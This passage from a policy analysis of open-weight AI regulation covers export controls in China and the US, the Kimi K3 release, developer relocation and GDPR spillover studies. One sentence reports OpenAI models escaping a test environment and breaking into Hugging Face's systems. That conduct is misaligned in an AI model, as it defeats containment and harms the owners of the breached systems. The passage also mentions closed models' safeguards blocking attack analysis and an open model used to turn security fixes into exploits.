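| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 175 days at release |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. The general figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 tests, reports a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. And companies may have had their best closed models for some time before releasing them.

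These figures partly support the minimum-rule argument, because they show that several developers can build models close to the frontier and are willing to publish them. They don't show that lenient law is the reason. They also suggest that a strict rule that applied only to the companies at the frontier would keep a capability from the public for months rather than years. AISI regards those months as time for defenders to prepare.

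The lag might grow if open-weight developers depend on the companies they are trying to catch up with. In July the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If Moonshot's progress relied on this, American companies could slow it by restricting access to their models. But Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought distillation was becoming less important.

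### Whether the loosest rule is the worst

The loosest rule is the "bottom" only if a stricter one would be better. Suppose the release in the payoff table brought each country a benefit of 2 instead of a harm of 2. Both governments would still loosen their rules, but each would end up with 2, compared with 0 if both stayed strict. A government that considers only its own residents can also be too strict for the world as a whole, because it ignores the benefits of a release to people abroad as well as the harms.

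Countries may reasonably want different rules. Lancieri and colleagues think multiple local regimes can work well because each country gets the rule it prefers. This argument is weaker for published weights, because a country that wants to keep a model out of circulation doesn't get that result.

Supporters of open release say that users can run a model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, and can rely on it because the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. AISI accepts these advantages and adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI, argues in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that privacy matters most to dissidents and journalists, because a government could otherwise obtain their plans from an AI company. Closed services also usually require a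 payment card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have.

Open release also benefits people whom the market serves badly. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to build a leading model, but they can adapt an open one to local languages and laws. The same article defends open release with a version of the minimum-rule argument. It predicts that if the United States restricted its developers, the world would use Chinese models instead, and China would gain the influence.

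Many of these uses don't need a model near the frontier. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would not affect the cassava app. Gladstein finds that models small enough for a phone can't run the AI assistants his activists want, but the activists may not need the most powerful models either.

Defending against hacking takes much the same skills as attacking, so it is harder to separate from the danger. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the attack code it needed to send them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead. According to Uren, it then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

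The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the claim by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in the same article because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment that supports this concern, in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

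A more general defence of acting alone is that dissidents and inventors have often done good by ignoring the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it was useful. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their concession central to its case against them.

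They also note that the curse is more serious when an action can't be undone. A government that wrongly forbids a release can permit it a year later, having lost a year's benefits, but one that wrongly permits a release can't recall the weights, even if it changes the law for the next model.

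## The case that developers' home governments decide

Usually only the developer's home government can stop a release before the weights are public. Its officials can summon the developer's managers, demand test results, order a delay and prosecute employees who ignore the order. Other governments can usually only restrict how people use the model after its release.

The home-government view accepts the minimum-rule argument but adds that very few countries have a capable developer, and that those developers can't easily leave. If this is right, predicting which models the world will be able to download requires knowing what two or three governments allow their own companies to do, and very little about the law anywhere else.

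### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only as a hosted model, and promised to publish the weights later that month, which gave governments some warning. American and British testers measured the model's hacking ability. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren reported. (The Entity List names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American goods and technology.) Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

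The Chinese government let the release of Kimi K3 go ahead. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that it could certainly have stopped the release, by legal or other means. He infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in Kimi K3, or in the earlier open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. That is plausible, though officials can also let a model through because they haven't examined it. They had at least talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai earlier in July about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

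This episode fits the home-government view, since American threats didn't stop the release and the Chinese government only had to leave it alone. But it is an imperfect test, because American officials had only threatened Moonshot, and their main complaint was about distillation rather than the plan to publish the weights.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed new limits on exporting AI technology. The commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biotechnology and solar power.

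The catalogue has a prohibited list and a restricted list. A ministry spokesperson, explaining an earlier revision, said that nobody may export a prohibited technology and that exporting a restricted one requires a licence (translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). Companies can freely export everything else but have to register the contract. The catalogue doesn't explain how officials decide whether to grant a licence, which other Chinese laws cover, as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) points out.

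Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, sets out the proposed thresholds for large models, based on a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. A model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train it.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights.
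- Its capability is among the top ten in the world.

A model can meet one of the first two conditions without meeting the other. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the parameters the model uses for each token × the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or part of one. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the compute threshold, but the model is well over the parameter threshold. If it used all its parameters for every token, training would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the model would exceed both thresholds.

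A developer could avoid these two thresholds by building a smaller or more efficient model, but the top-ten condition would still cover that model if it performed well enough. The condition also adjusts as the field advances, whereas a fixed FLOP threshold covers more and more ordinary models over time. However, a developer can't know in advance where its model will rank, and different tests produce different rankings.

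Some of the proposed controls apply to models of any size. Stan reports that China would ban exports of models trained on what its law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) lists AI-driven generation of malicious code among the prohibited technologies and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities among the restricted ones. The effect on general models depends on how officials apply those two entries. A model built to help programmers can also generate malicious code if it can write a working exploit. If officials applied the prohibition to such models, their developers couldn't publish them.

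For most restricted models, though, the ministry has promised to make publication easy. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report a ministry spokesperson's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua. Developers that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, so that in most cases they could export as soon as they filed. The spokesperson said that the basic test was whether restricted technology moved from inside China to outside it. This is how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model:

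| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes new weights | Licence needed, normally automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, may be automatic |
| Gives foreign customers access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
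| Supplies technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Selling a model privately to one foreign bank could therefore face more scrutiny than publishing it worldwide. Publication also ends the government's control over the model, because public technology falls outside the catalogue. The automatic licence is the last point at which officials could object, and it gives them formal notice of what a company is about to publish, which they may not have had before.

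### The duty to register

The thresholds and licences are only a proposal, but the ministries introduced a separate duty on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register the export with the commerce ministry. The duty includes exports that had already begun but weren't complete. It applies in four situations:

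1. A company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
2. A company licenses technology in China for use abroad.
3. The owner or controller of the technology changes to a foreign one.
4. The ministry requires registration in some other case.

Open-weight release isn't named on this list, but it arguably falls under the second item, because a developer that publishes weights under an open licence permits people abroad to use them. The registration form is better suited to ordinary sales, because exporters have to identify the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, and none of these has an obvious answer for a free file that anyone can download.

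On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian said that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration process for open-source release and overseas licensing. Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax registered some of its recent models and some it had not yet released. A developer can therefore register a model before releasing its weights.

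English-language coverage described this as permission. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the companies had "won state approval". Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) quotes the weaker Chinese wording of the post, which said that they had completed registration formalities. The announcement itself only requires exporters to register, not to wait for an answer. The two companies' experience shows that the process can be quick, but not how the ministry would treat a model that worried it. The account that reported the news also belongs to the state broadcaster's network.

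Some companies may welcome the change. A founder who sells AI services to foreign businesses told Cailian Press that small developers had long had to guess where the legal limits were and had held back from foreign business to avoid risk. If that is true, a control with easy registration could lead to more releases, at least from cautious companies.

The comment period closed on 15 November. By early December there was no sign of a final catalogue, so registration was still the only part in force.

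### How the draft would apply to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent more than the proposed limit, so it would count as restricted regardless of its training compute. It would probably also meet the top-ten condition. When Uren wrote in July, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on the Vals AI index and first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on website coding.

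The controls would nevertheless not apply to the model, because Moonshot had published the weights almost three months before the announcement and the draft excludes technology that is already public. Moonshot could help a foreign bank install the published version without a licence. If it had since improved the model and kept the new weights private, it would need a licence to install those on the bank's servers.

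If the same rules had been in force in July, Moonshot would have needed a licence before uploading the weights, but it could have expected to get one automatically. The release might still have happened on the same day. The result would have been different only if officials had suspended automatic licensing or decided that the model's hacking ability put it on the prohibited list.

Moonshot's next model was less able to carry out cyberattacks. On 27 October, China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited this ability. The launch came eleven days after the draft controls on malicious code, which suggests a connection, but developers usually settle a model's training well before launch, and Moonshot may have had other reasons.

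Chinese scholars had proposed stricter systems. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier plan by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. Huang Li wanted to bar developers from publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. The ministries' draft also sorts technology by sensitivity, but its automatic licences would exempt most frontier models from the security assessment Chen proposed.

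### American controls on models and weights

The United States tried to control weights first. In January 2025, the government issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Published weights were exempt, so an American developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single company in Singapore but could have posted them publicly without one.

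The rule never applied in practice. Cheung and Wang write that the government rescinded it two days before companies would have had to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the same decision as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Cheung and Wang found no replacement as of August 2026.

The government acted much more forcefully in June 2026, when it ordered restrictions on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Commerce Department issued the order as a letter to one company, which is quicker than writing a rule for the whole industry. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department relied on a power to set temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and another to require a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and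 Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had controlled things such as software and technical information, but had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet wasn't an export, as long as the software itself wasn't transferred. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

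Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unavailable while the lawyers argued. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not exempt users of Fable 5. By 9 July the government had removed the controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The home government had closed and reopened worldwide access to two models within a month, on legal authority that no court had confirmed.

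Informal requests can have a similar effect. On the same day as the second letter, another American developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Mayer Brown reports that the company shared the partners' names with officials and called the arrangement a short-term step.

Cheung and Wang conclude that the United States has no legal tool for controlling model weights. This is clearest for weights that a foreign company has already published. They cite Chinese legal scholars who think that uploading a file to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, which takes it outside the export rules. The conclusion is less certain for an American developer that hasn't yet published, because the Commerce Department could send the developer the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, and the developer would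 have to decide whether to obey before a court had ruled. If the government does exempt American open-weight models from its voluntary review, as Hess reported, it has so far moved toward less control.

### American threats against a Chinese developer

American officials had fewer options with Moonshot. They could punish the company or restrict Americans who dealt with it, but they couldn't order it to keep its weights private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List in 2025, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. But the list formally restricts what people supply to a company, and somebody who downloads a free file supplies nothing. A listing would do more to cut Moonshot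 off from American chips and business partners than to keep Americans from running Kimi K3.

The threats set off an argument in the United States about whether to ban Chinese open-weight models altogether. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) linked the argument to the models' growing use abroad. Cheung and Wang note that proposals by July included bans by country of origin and labels showing where a model came from. Such measures could matter to a bank or a government department, but they would be hard to enforce against someone running the model privately and wouldn't affect downloads in other countries.

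Anthropic and Nvidia opposed a blanket ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted the government to control exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. The first two measures would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, including Moonshot.

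All three of Amodei's measures would apply before publication. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of chips is one such chokepoint, and it gives a country that makes chips some influence over models that foreign developers train. This is an exception to the home-government view, but limiting chips is an imprecise tool because a shortage slows a developer's harmless models as much as its dangerous ones.

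### Whether a developer can leave

A home government has less power if its developers can move abroad. The competition argument assumes they can, or at least that governments fear they will. Moving a company's legal headquarters is fairly easy, but a developer also needs its researchers and a very large supply of chips to keep building leading models.

The United States has a strong hold on its developers because a developer that left for a country with looser rules would have trouble finding as much computing power there. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts, according to figures cited by Cheung and Wang.

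For a Chinese developer, the same figures are a reason to leave. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Chinese developers' staff and customers, and the government's control over the technology they have already built, do more than chips to keep them at home.

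Manus, a company that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), tested that last tie. A Chinese team launched Manus in March 2025 and later moved its registered headquarters to Singapore. Meta then bought the company. In April 2026, Caixin reported, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to undo the purchase.

Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026) gives a fuller account, but it is an unsigned newsletter, so its details need some caution. It reports that Manus had kept two affiliated companies in Beijing. The commission found that the Chinese and Singaporean businesses had never fully separated, that the team had developed the core technology in China and that the product processed large amounts of user data. The commission relied partly on the export catalogue that Announcement No. 48 would amend. On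 this account, the technology remained within the government's reach after the headquarters moved.

The possibility of such an order makes a threat to leave less credible. Suppose looser rules abroad would save a developer 50 over several years and moving would cost 30, so it would gain 20 by leaving. If there is an even chance that its home government will block the move after the developer has spent the money, the expected saving falls to 25, and the developer should expect to lose 5. In this example, the move stops being worthwhile once the chance of a block exceeds 40 per cent.

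Replacing staff and computing power would also delay a developer. If it took six months, it would roughly double the lag of four to seven months that AISI estimated.

The third item on China's registration list now covers part of what Manus did. A company must register before control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner, even if no files or employees move. But the ministry's test is whether technology leaves China. Chinese researchers who started a company in Singapore and trained a new model there might therefore export little beyond any restricted training methods they brought with them.

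Manus is only one case, and it is weak evidence about frontier developers because it built its agent on other companies' models and had no large training operation to move. Other AI companies have left China without such trouble, including HeyGen, a maker of video avatars that began in Shenzhen and is now based in Los Angeles. There is no well-known case of a developer of leading models moving to another country to escape rules on release. That may be because moving is hard, or because neither of the two main home governments has yet restricted release much.

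Strict rules could still lead founders to start new companies in other countries. Founders can choose a country before they hire anyone, buy chips or create technology that a government could stop them from exporting. A government that keeps its current developers may therefore still lose future ones, and that loss would take years to show up in the number of models released.

### A common minimum or separate gates

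Under the Chinese and American measures, each government can block or allow releases by its own developers, and its decision doesn't bind the other. The measures could in principle amount to a minimum standard that every powerful open-weight model must meet, wherever it comes from, but they look more like separate national controls.

| Measure | Foreign customer uses a hosted model | Developer sends weights abroad privately | Developer publishes weights |
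|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, January 2025 (never applied) | No licence | Licence for advanced closed models | No licence |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 (removed by 9 July) | Licence | Licence | Untested |
| China's draft, October 2026 | No licence | Licence for restricted models, automatic in some cases | Licence for restricted models, normally automatic |

The American order cut off customers who had no access to the weights, while China's draft leaves hosted access alone and covers technology that crosses the border. Neither government's measures require a developer to pass a safety test before publishing weights. China's proposed bans on malicious code technology and on models trained on core data come closest to a minimum safety standard, but they would apply only to exports from China.

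In the Straits Times opinion article *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so. The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are consistent with this. If officials later wanted to stop a particular release, they would already have a registration system and, once the catalogue is final, could refuse a licence. They wouldn't need to persuade the United States or the EU to do the same.

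If one country's government blocked open release, the effect would depend on the open-weight models still available from the other country. Going by Raschka's December comparison, if China had kept its best models closed, the best open-weight models available would have been American ones about three months less advanced, while the same decision by the United States alone would not have changed which open-weight model was the best in the world. These estimates assume that each country's developers would have made the same progress without the other's published weights. If American developers rely on Chinese releases, a Chinese restriction would slow them too, and the loss would exceed three months.

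The minimum-rule argument explains whether some model at a given capability level will be public, and the home-government view explains which model that will be and how soon it will be released.

If China and the United States both required the same tests before publication, and neither waived them, the tests would set a minimum standard for today's leading open-weight models. But the next important developer might be in a third country. It could be Mistral AI, for example, which publishes models from France. The EU is both Mistral's home and a large, strict market, so a strict EU rule could stop Mistral from releasing a model even if the rule had no effect on developers in China or the United States.

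## Evidence from privacy and product law

A strict EU rule on releasing models might change what developers in Beijing or San Francisco publish. That depends partly on how often companies follow a strict market's rules in places where the law doesn't require it. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on privacy law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, before it collects personal data, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what it holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law covers companies based in the EU wherever their customers live, and foreign companies that serve or monitor people in the EU. It doesn't cover a foreign company's dealings with customers outside the EU, so a de facto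 effect would show up there, for instance in how an American website treats Americans.

### What websites changed in 2018

Most websites load advertisements, videos, visitor counters and other material from other companies' servers. These connections can pass on data about the visitor, so their number is a rough measure of tracking. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each one contacted, which averaged 15.6 per site. They sorted the sites by the owner's location and by audience, which they inferred from each site's domain name, language and traffic. They then estimated how far the count dropped immediately after the GDPR took effect, allowing for the existing trend.

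| Site owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row shows the apparent de facto effect. Sites not covered by the law also cut their connections, but by less than a third as much as European sites with European audiences. On a site with 15 outside connections, a 2.2 per cent cut is about a third of one connection.

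The drop didn't last either. By mid-November the count for non-EU sites with non-EU audiences was well above its level before the GDPR. Their use of cookies, small files that let a company recognise a visitor's device, also returned to its earlier level within months, while cookie use stayed lower on sites covered by the law.

Some of the 2.2 per cent may not have been voluntary. A foreign site with a few European customers could still fall under the GDPR, and in 2018 many companies couldn't tell whether they did. Almost all of the drop across the sample came from sites outside the world's 1,000 most visited, and small sites are the least likely to have a lawyer who could tell them whether the law applied. Advertising companies may also have changed their own code, which would have altered every site that used it without any decision by the site's owner. That would still be a de facto effect,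 but it would have depended on a few suppliers.

### What American companies promised Americans

Privacy policies give less support to the Brussels effect. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) collected the policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were popular in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU. Half of that group added at least 10 per cent new text to their policies between April and July 2018, whereas 6 per cent had done so over the previous winter, so the GDPR almost certainly prompted many of the changes.

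Revised policies didn't always give American users new rights, however. Pinterest's revised American policy offered users the right to see, correct or delete their data only if they lived in Europe. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. WhatsApp gave Europeans a new policy in 2018 but didn't change its American one until 2020.

Frankenreiter measured the rights that privacy policies grant, rather than their wording, in a sample of 150 American sites whose policies coders had checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. The average American site met 3.0 requirements for Europeans and 1.2 for Americans. European sites met 6.1 on average, so many of the American sites apparently didn't think the GDPR applied to them.

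Counting sites understates how many people the law reached. Google and Facebook gave users everywhere essentially the same new privacy policy, and four of the five largest online services chose to comply worldwide. Few sites promised European-style rights, but an American in 2018 could easily have spent most of their time online on those that did.

Frankenreiter also tested Bradford's explanation, that some companies extended these rights to avoid the cost of separate versions. If so, sites with many European visitors should have been more likely to treat everyone alike, as should small sites, which have fewer users over whom to spread the cost of a second system. Among 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found no clear link between the share of European visitors and whether a site extended the new rights to Americans. Larger sites were more likely to extend them,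 as were dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy. Frankenreiter infers that companies wanted to attract customers or persuade American politicians that no new law was necessary.

Seventy sites are too few to rule out a link with European visitors. Large companies may also have systems that are harder to divide, in which case their behaviour would fit the cost explanation. But the motive affects how long a company will keep its promise. A company that can't afford two versions will follow the strict rule even if it dislikes it, whereas one that follows it to protect its reputation can stop. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user request erasure of their data, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

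*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024), a more recent study, seems to contradict Frankenreiter. It compared what companies told their American and European customers, and concluded that the cost of meeting different standards within one company helped to explain the spread. According to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers, 75 per cent of the 177 firms sampled used exactly the same policy for both groups.

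The two sets of results can be reconciled. A company can use one policy for everyone and still reserve some rights for Europeans, as Pinterest did. It can also use one policy that meets few of the GDPR's requirements for anybody, and Davis says in the interview that many American policies still don't reflect the law. The 75 per cent figure therefore measures how often companies use a single policy, not how often they give Americans European rights.

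Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor that a firm would extend GDPR terms to Americans. They suggest that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. An office in the EU also exposes a company to European regulators, so some of these firms may instead have been cautious about how far the law reached.

### What companies did when people asked

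A company may not keep the promises in its privacy policy. In *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) tested what happened when people used their privacy rights. In April and May 2018, volunteers in Canada and the EU asked 35 airlines and social media companies for a copy of their personal data. Canada suits this test because its federal privacy law hadn't changed and so couldn't explain any improvement there.

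Twenty companies received requests from both Canada and Europe. Twelve gave the same answer, or nearly the same, to both. Of the other eight, four were more helpful to the European and four to the Canadian. Google sent the Canadian a log of internet addresses that it didn't send the European, and Microsoft did the reverse. The differences seemed to depend on which employee answered, and sometimes on how persistent the customer was. United Airlines sent data to a European who had tried a web form, a phone line and a dead email address before mailing a letter to headquarters, while the Canadian gave up after one email.

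Similar treatment could mean that European standards had spread or that companies were giving little to anyone. Mahieu and colleagues therefore compared their results with studies from 2013, when Canadians received a helpful response to 1 of 11 requests to social media companies, compared with 5 of 21 in 2018. Those numbers are very small, and by 2018 many of the companies offered download tools that would have helped regardless of the law. Mahieu and colleagues nevertheless conclude, from a statistical analysis of the requests in both places and both periods, that the GDPR improved the treatment of Canadians. They credit enforcement, because Europeans already had a right of access under a 1995 directive and the main change was that companies now feared the fines.

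This result and Frankenreiter's may both be right. Once a company has trained staff to answer requests, they can easily answer Canadians too. Promising in writing to answer Canadians is a bigger commitment, because a regulator or court might later enforce it.

Facebook's behaviour in 2018 shows the same caution about legal commitments. In April the company announced new privacy protections for all users worldwide. That spring it also moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and elsewhere from terms with its Irish subsidiary to terms with its American parent company. Under the Irish terms, the GDPR would have covered these users even though they lived outside Europe. After the move, they had Facebook's promise of privacy protections but could not complain to a European regulator if it broke that promise. Some commentators thought this was the main reason for the move.

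Facebook turned on facial recognition in the EU only for users who agreed to it, but left it on by default for many Americans. The US government later brought a case against Facebook that was partly about how it handled consent for facial recognition, and the company settled for $5 billion in 2019. So if a company copies a foreign rule into its own policy, its home regulator may be able to enforce that policy.

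In May 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main individual rights to customers worldwide, and in 2019 it said it would apply the core rights in California's new privacy law throughout the United States. The audio company Sonos also adopted GDPR terms globally. These are de facto effects, but announcements can't show how common they are, because companies that kept separate rules for different regions had no reason to say so.

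### What visitors in different countries get now

Newer studies load the same websites from several countries and compare the results, so they don't depend on companies' descriptions of themselves. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries. The sites made 50.5 per cent fewer connections to trackers when visited from Germany or Spain than when visited from the eight countries outside the EU. If sites followed the EU's rule everywhere, there would be little or no gap.

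Other studies also find less tracking of visitors from the EU. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) reports tracking cookies on 30 per cent of sites when visited from the EU and 43 per cent when visited from elsewhere. For sites with no visible cookie banner, the notice that asks visitors to accept tracking, *RegTrack* (2026) reports 8 to 10 tracking domains for visitors in the EU and 37 to 58 for visitors outside it. Much of the overall gap disappears once visitors in the EU click "accept".

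Consent banners have spread more than the privacy protection that should come with them. Yu and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the sites they studied showed a banner in all ten countries. They call this a moderate Brussels effect, but think EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in Europe. A site that shows a banner in Brazil is using one design across countries, but may still track Brazilians before they agree.

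*The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) describes a program that automatically accepted consent banners, and did so on only about 10 per cent fewer sites when browsing from the United States, Japan and Brazil than from Europe. The mix of sites may partly explain why this looks so different from the 28 per cent. According to *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2021), companies often choose which rules to follow based on a site's country domain rather than the visitor's location. A German newspaper with a .de address would then show the same banner to readers in Tokyo and Berlin. Visitors' location made more difference on .com sites, which are more likely to serve several markets. So the more banners a study finds outside Europe, the more important it is to check whether the sites are aimed at Europeans.

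### Why it is hard to prove that EU law was the cause

These comparisons between countries show differences in how sites treat people, but not how the GDPR changed that treatment. American sites might track visitors twice as much as European ones, yet still less than they would have without the GDPR.

Economists usually estimate a law's effect by comparing a group it affects with one it doesn't. Suppose the average European site cuts its trackers from 20 to 15, and the average American site from 20 to 18. If something else caused the American fall, such as browsers that block trackers, and it affected European sites equally, the GDPR removed 3 trackers per site in Europe and none in America. If American sites were copying the GDPR and nothing else had changed, it removed 5 in Europe and 2 in America. The tracker counts are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from them whether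 there was a Brussels effect. If there was, the GDPR also changed the American sites, so they can't serve as the unaffected group.

Peukert and colleagues admit that they have no clean comparison group. They rely on timing, because a sudden drop in the week a law takes effect is unlikely to be a coincidence. But two other events in 2018 could also have reduced tracking. In March, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Connections to Facebook's servers fell among most groups of sites after the scandal, but they fell much further after the GDPR took effect. In the autumn, new versions of the Safari and Firefox browsers blocked many tracking cookies, and cookie use dropped again on all types of site. Researchers who compared only 2017 with 2019 could easily have attributed that later drop to the GDPR.

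*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) estimates that the law reduced trackers by 3.9 per site. The estimate falls to 2.9 when the comparison includes only EU users on EU sites and American users on non-EU sites. Removing the mixed cases should have raised the estimate if EU law had spilled over into them, so the paper concludes that any spillover was limited. But a Brussels effect would also reach Americans on non-EU sites, who remain in the comparison group. If the GDPR had led every site in that group to drop one tracker, this check would have missed it.

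Research on website use after the GDPR provides weak evidence in the other direction. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimated a larger effect when it excluded the non-EU sites most likely to have followed the GDPR. Some voluntary compliance would produce this result, but the result doesn't show how much there was.

### Governments that copied EU privacy law

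The de jure effect of EU privacy law is older than the GDPR. Since 1995 the EU has restricted transfers of personal data to countries without what it considers adequate protection. When Canada drafted its federal privacy law, it wanted the EU to judge its protection adequate, according to research that Mahieu and colleagues cite. The law took effect in January 2001, and the EU found it adequate that December.

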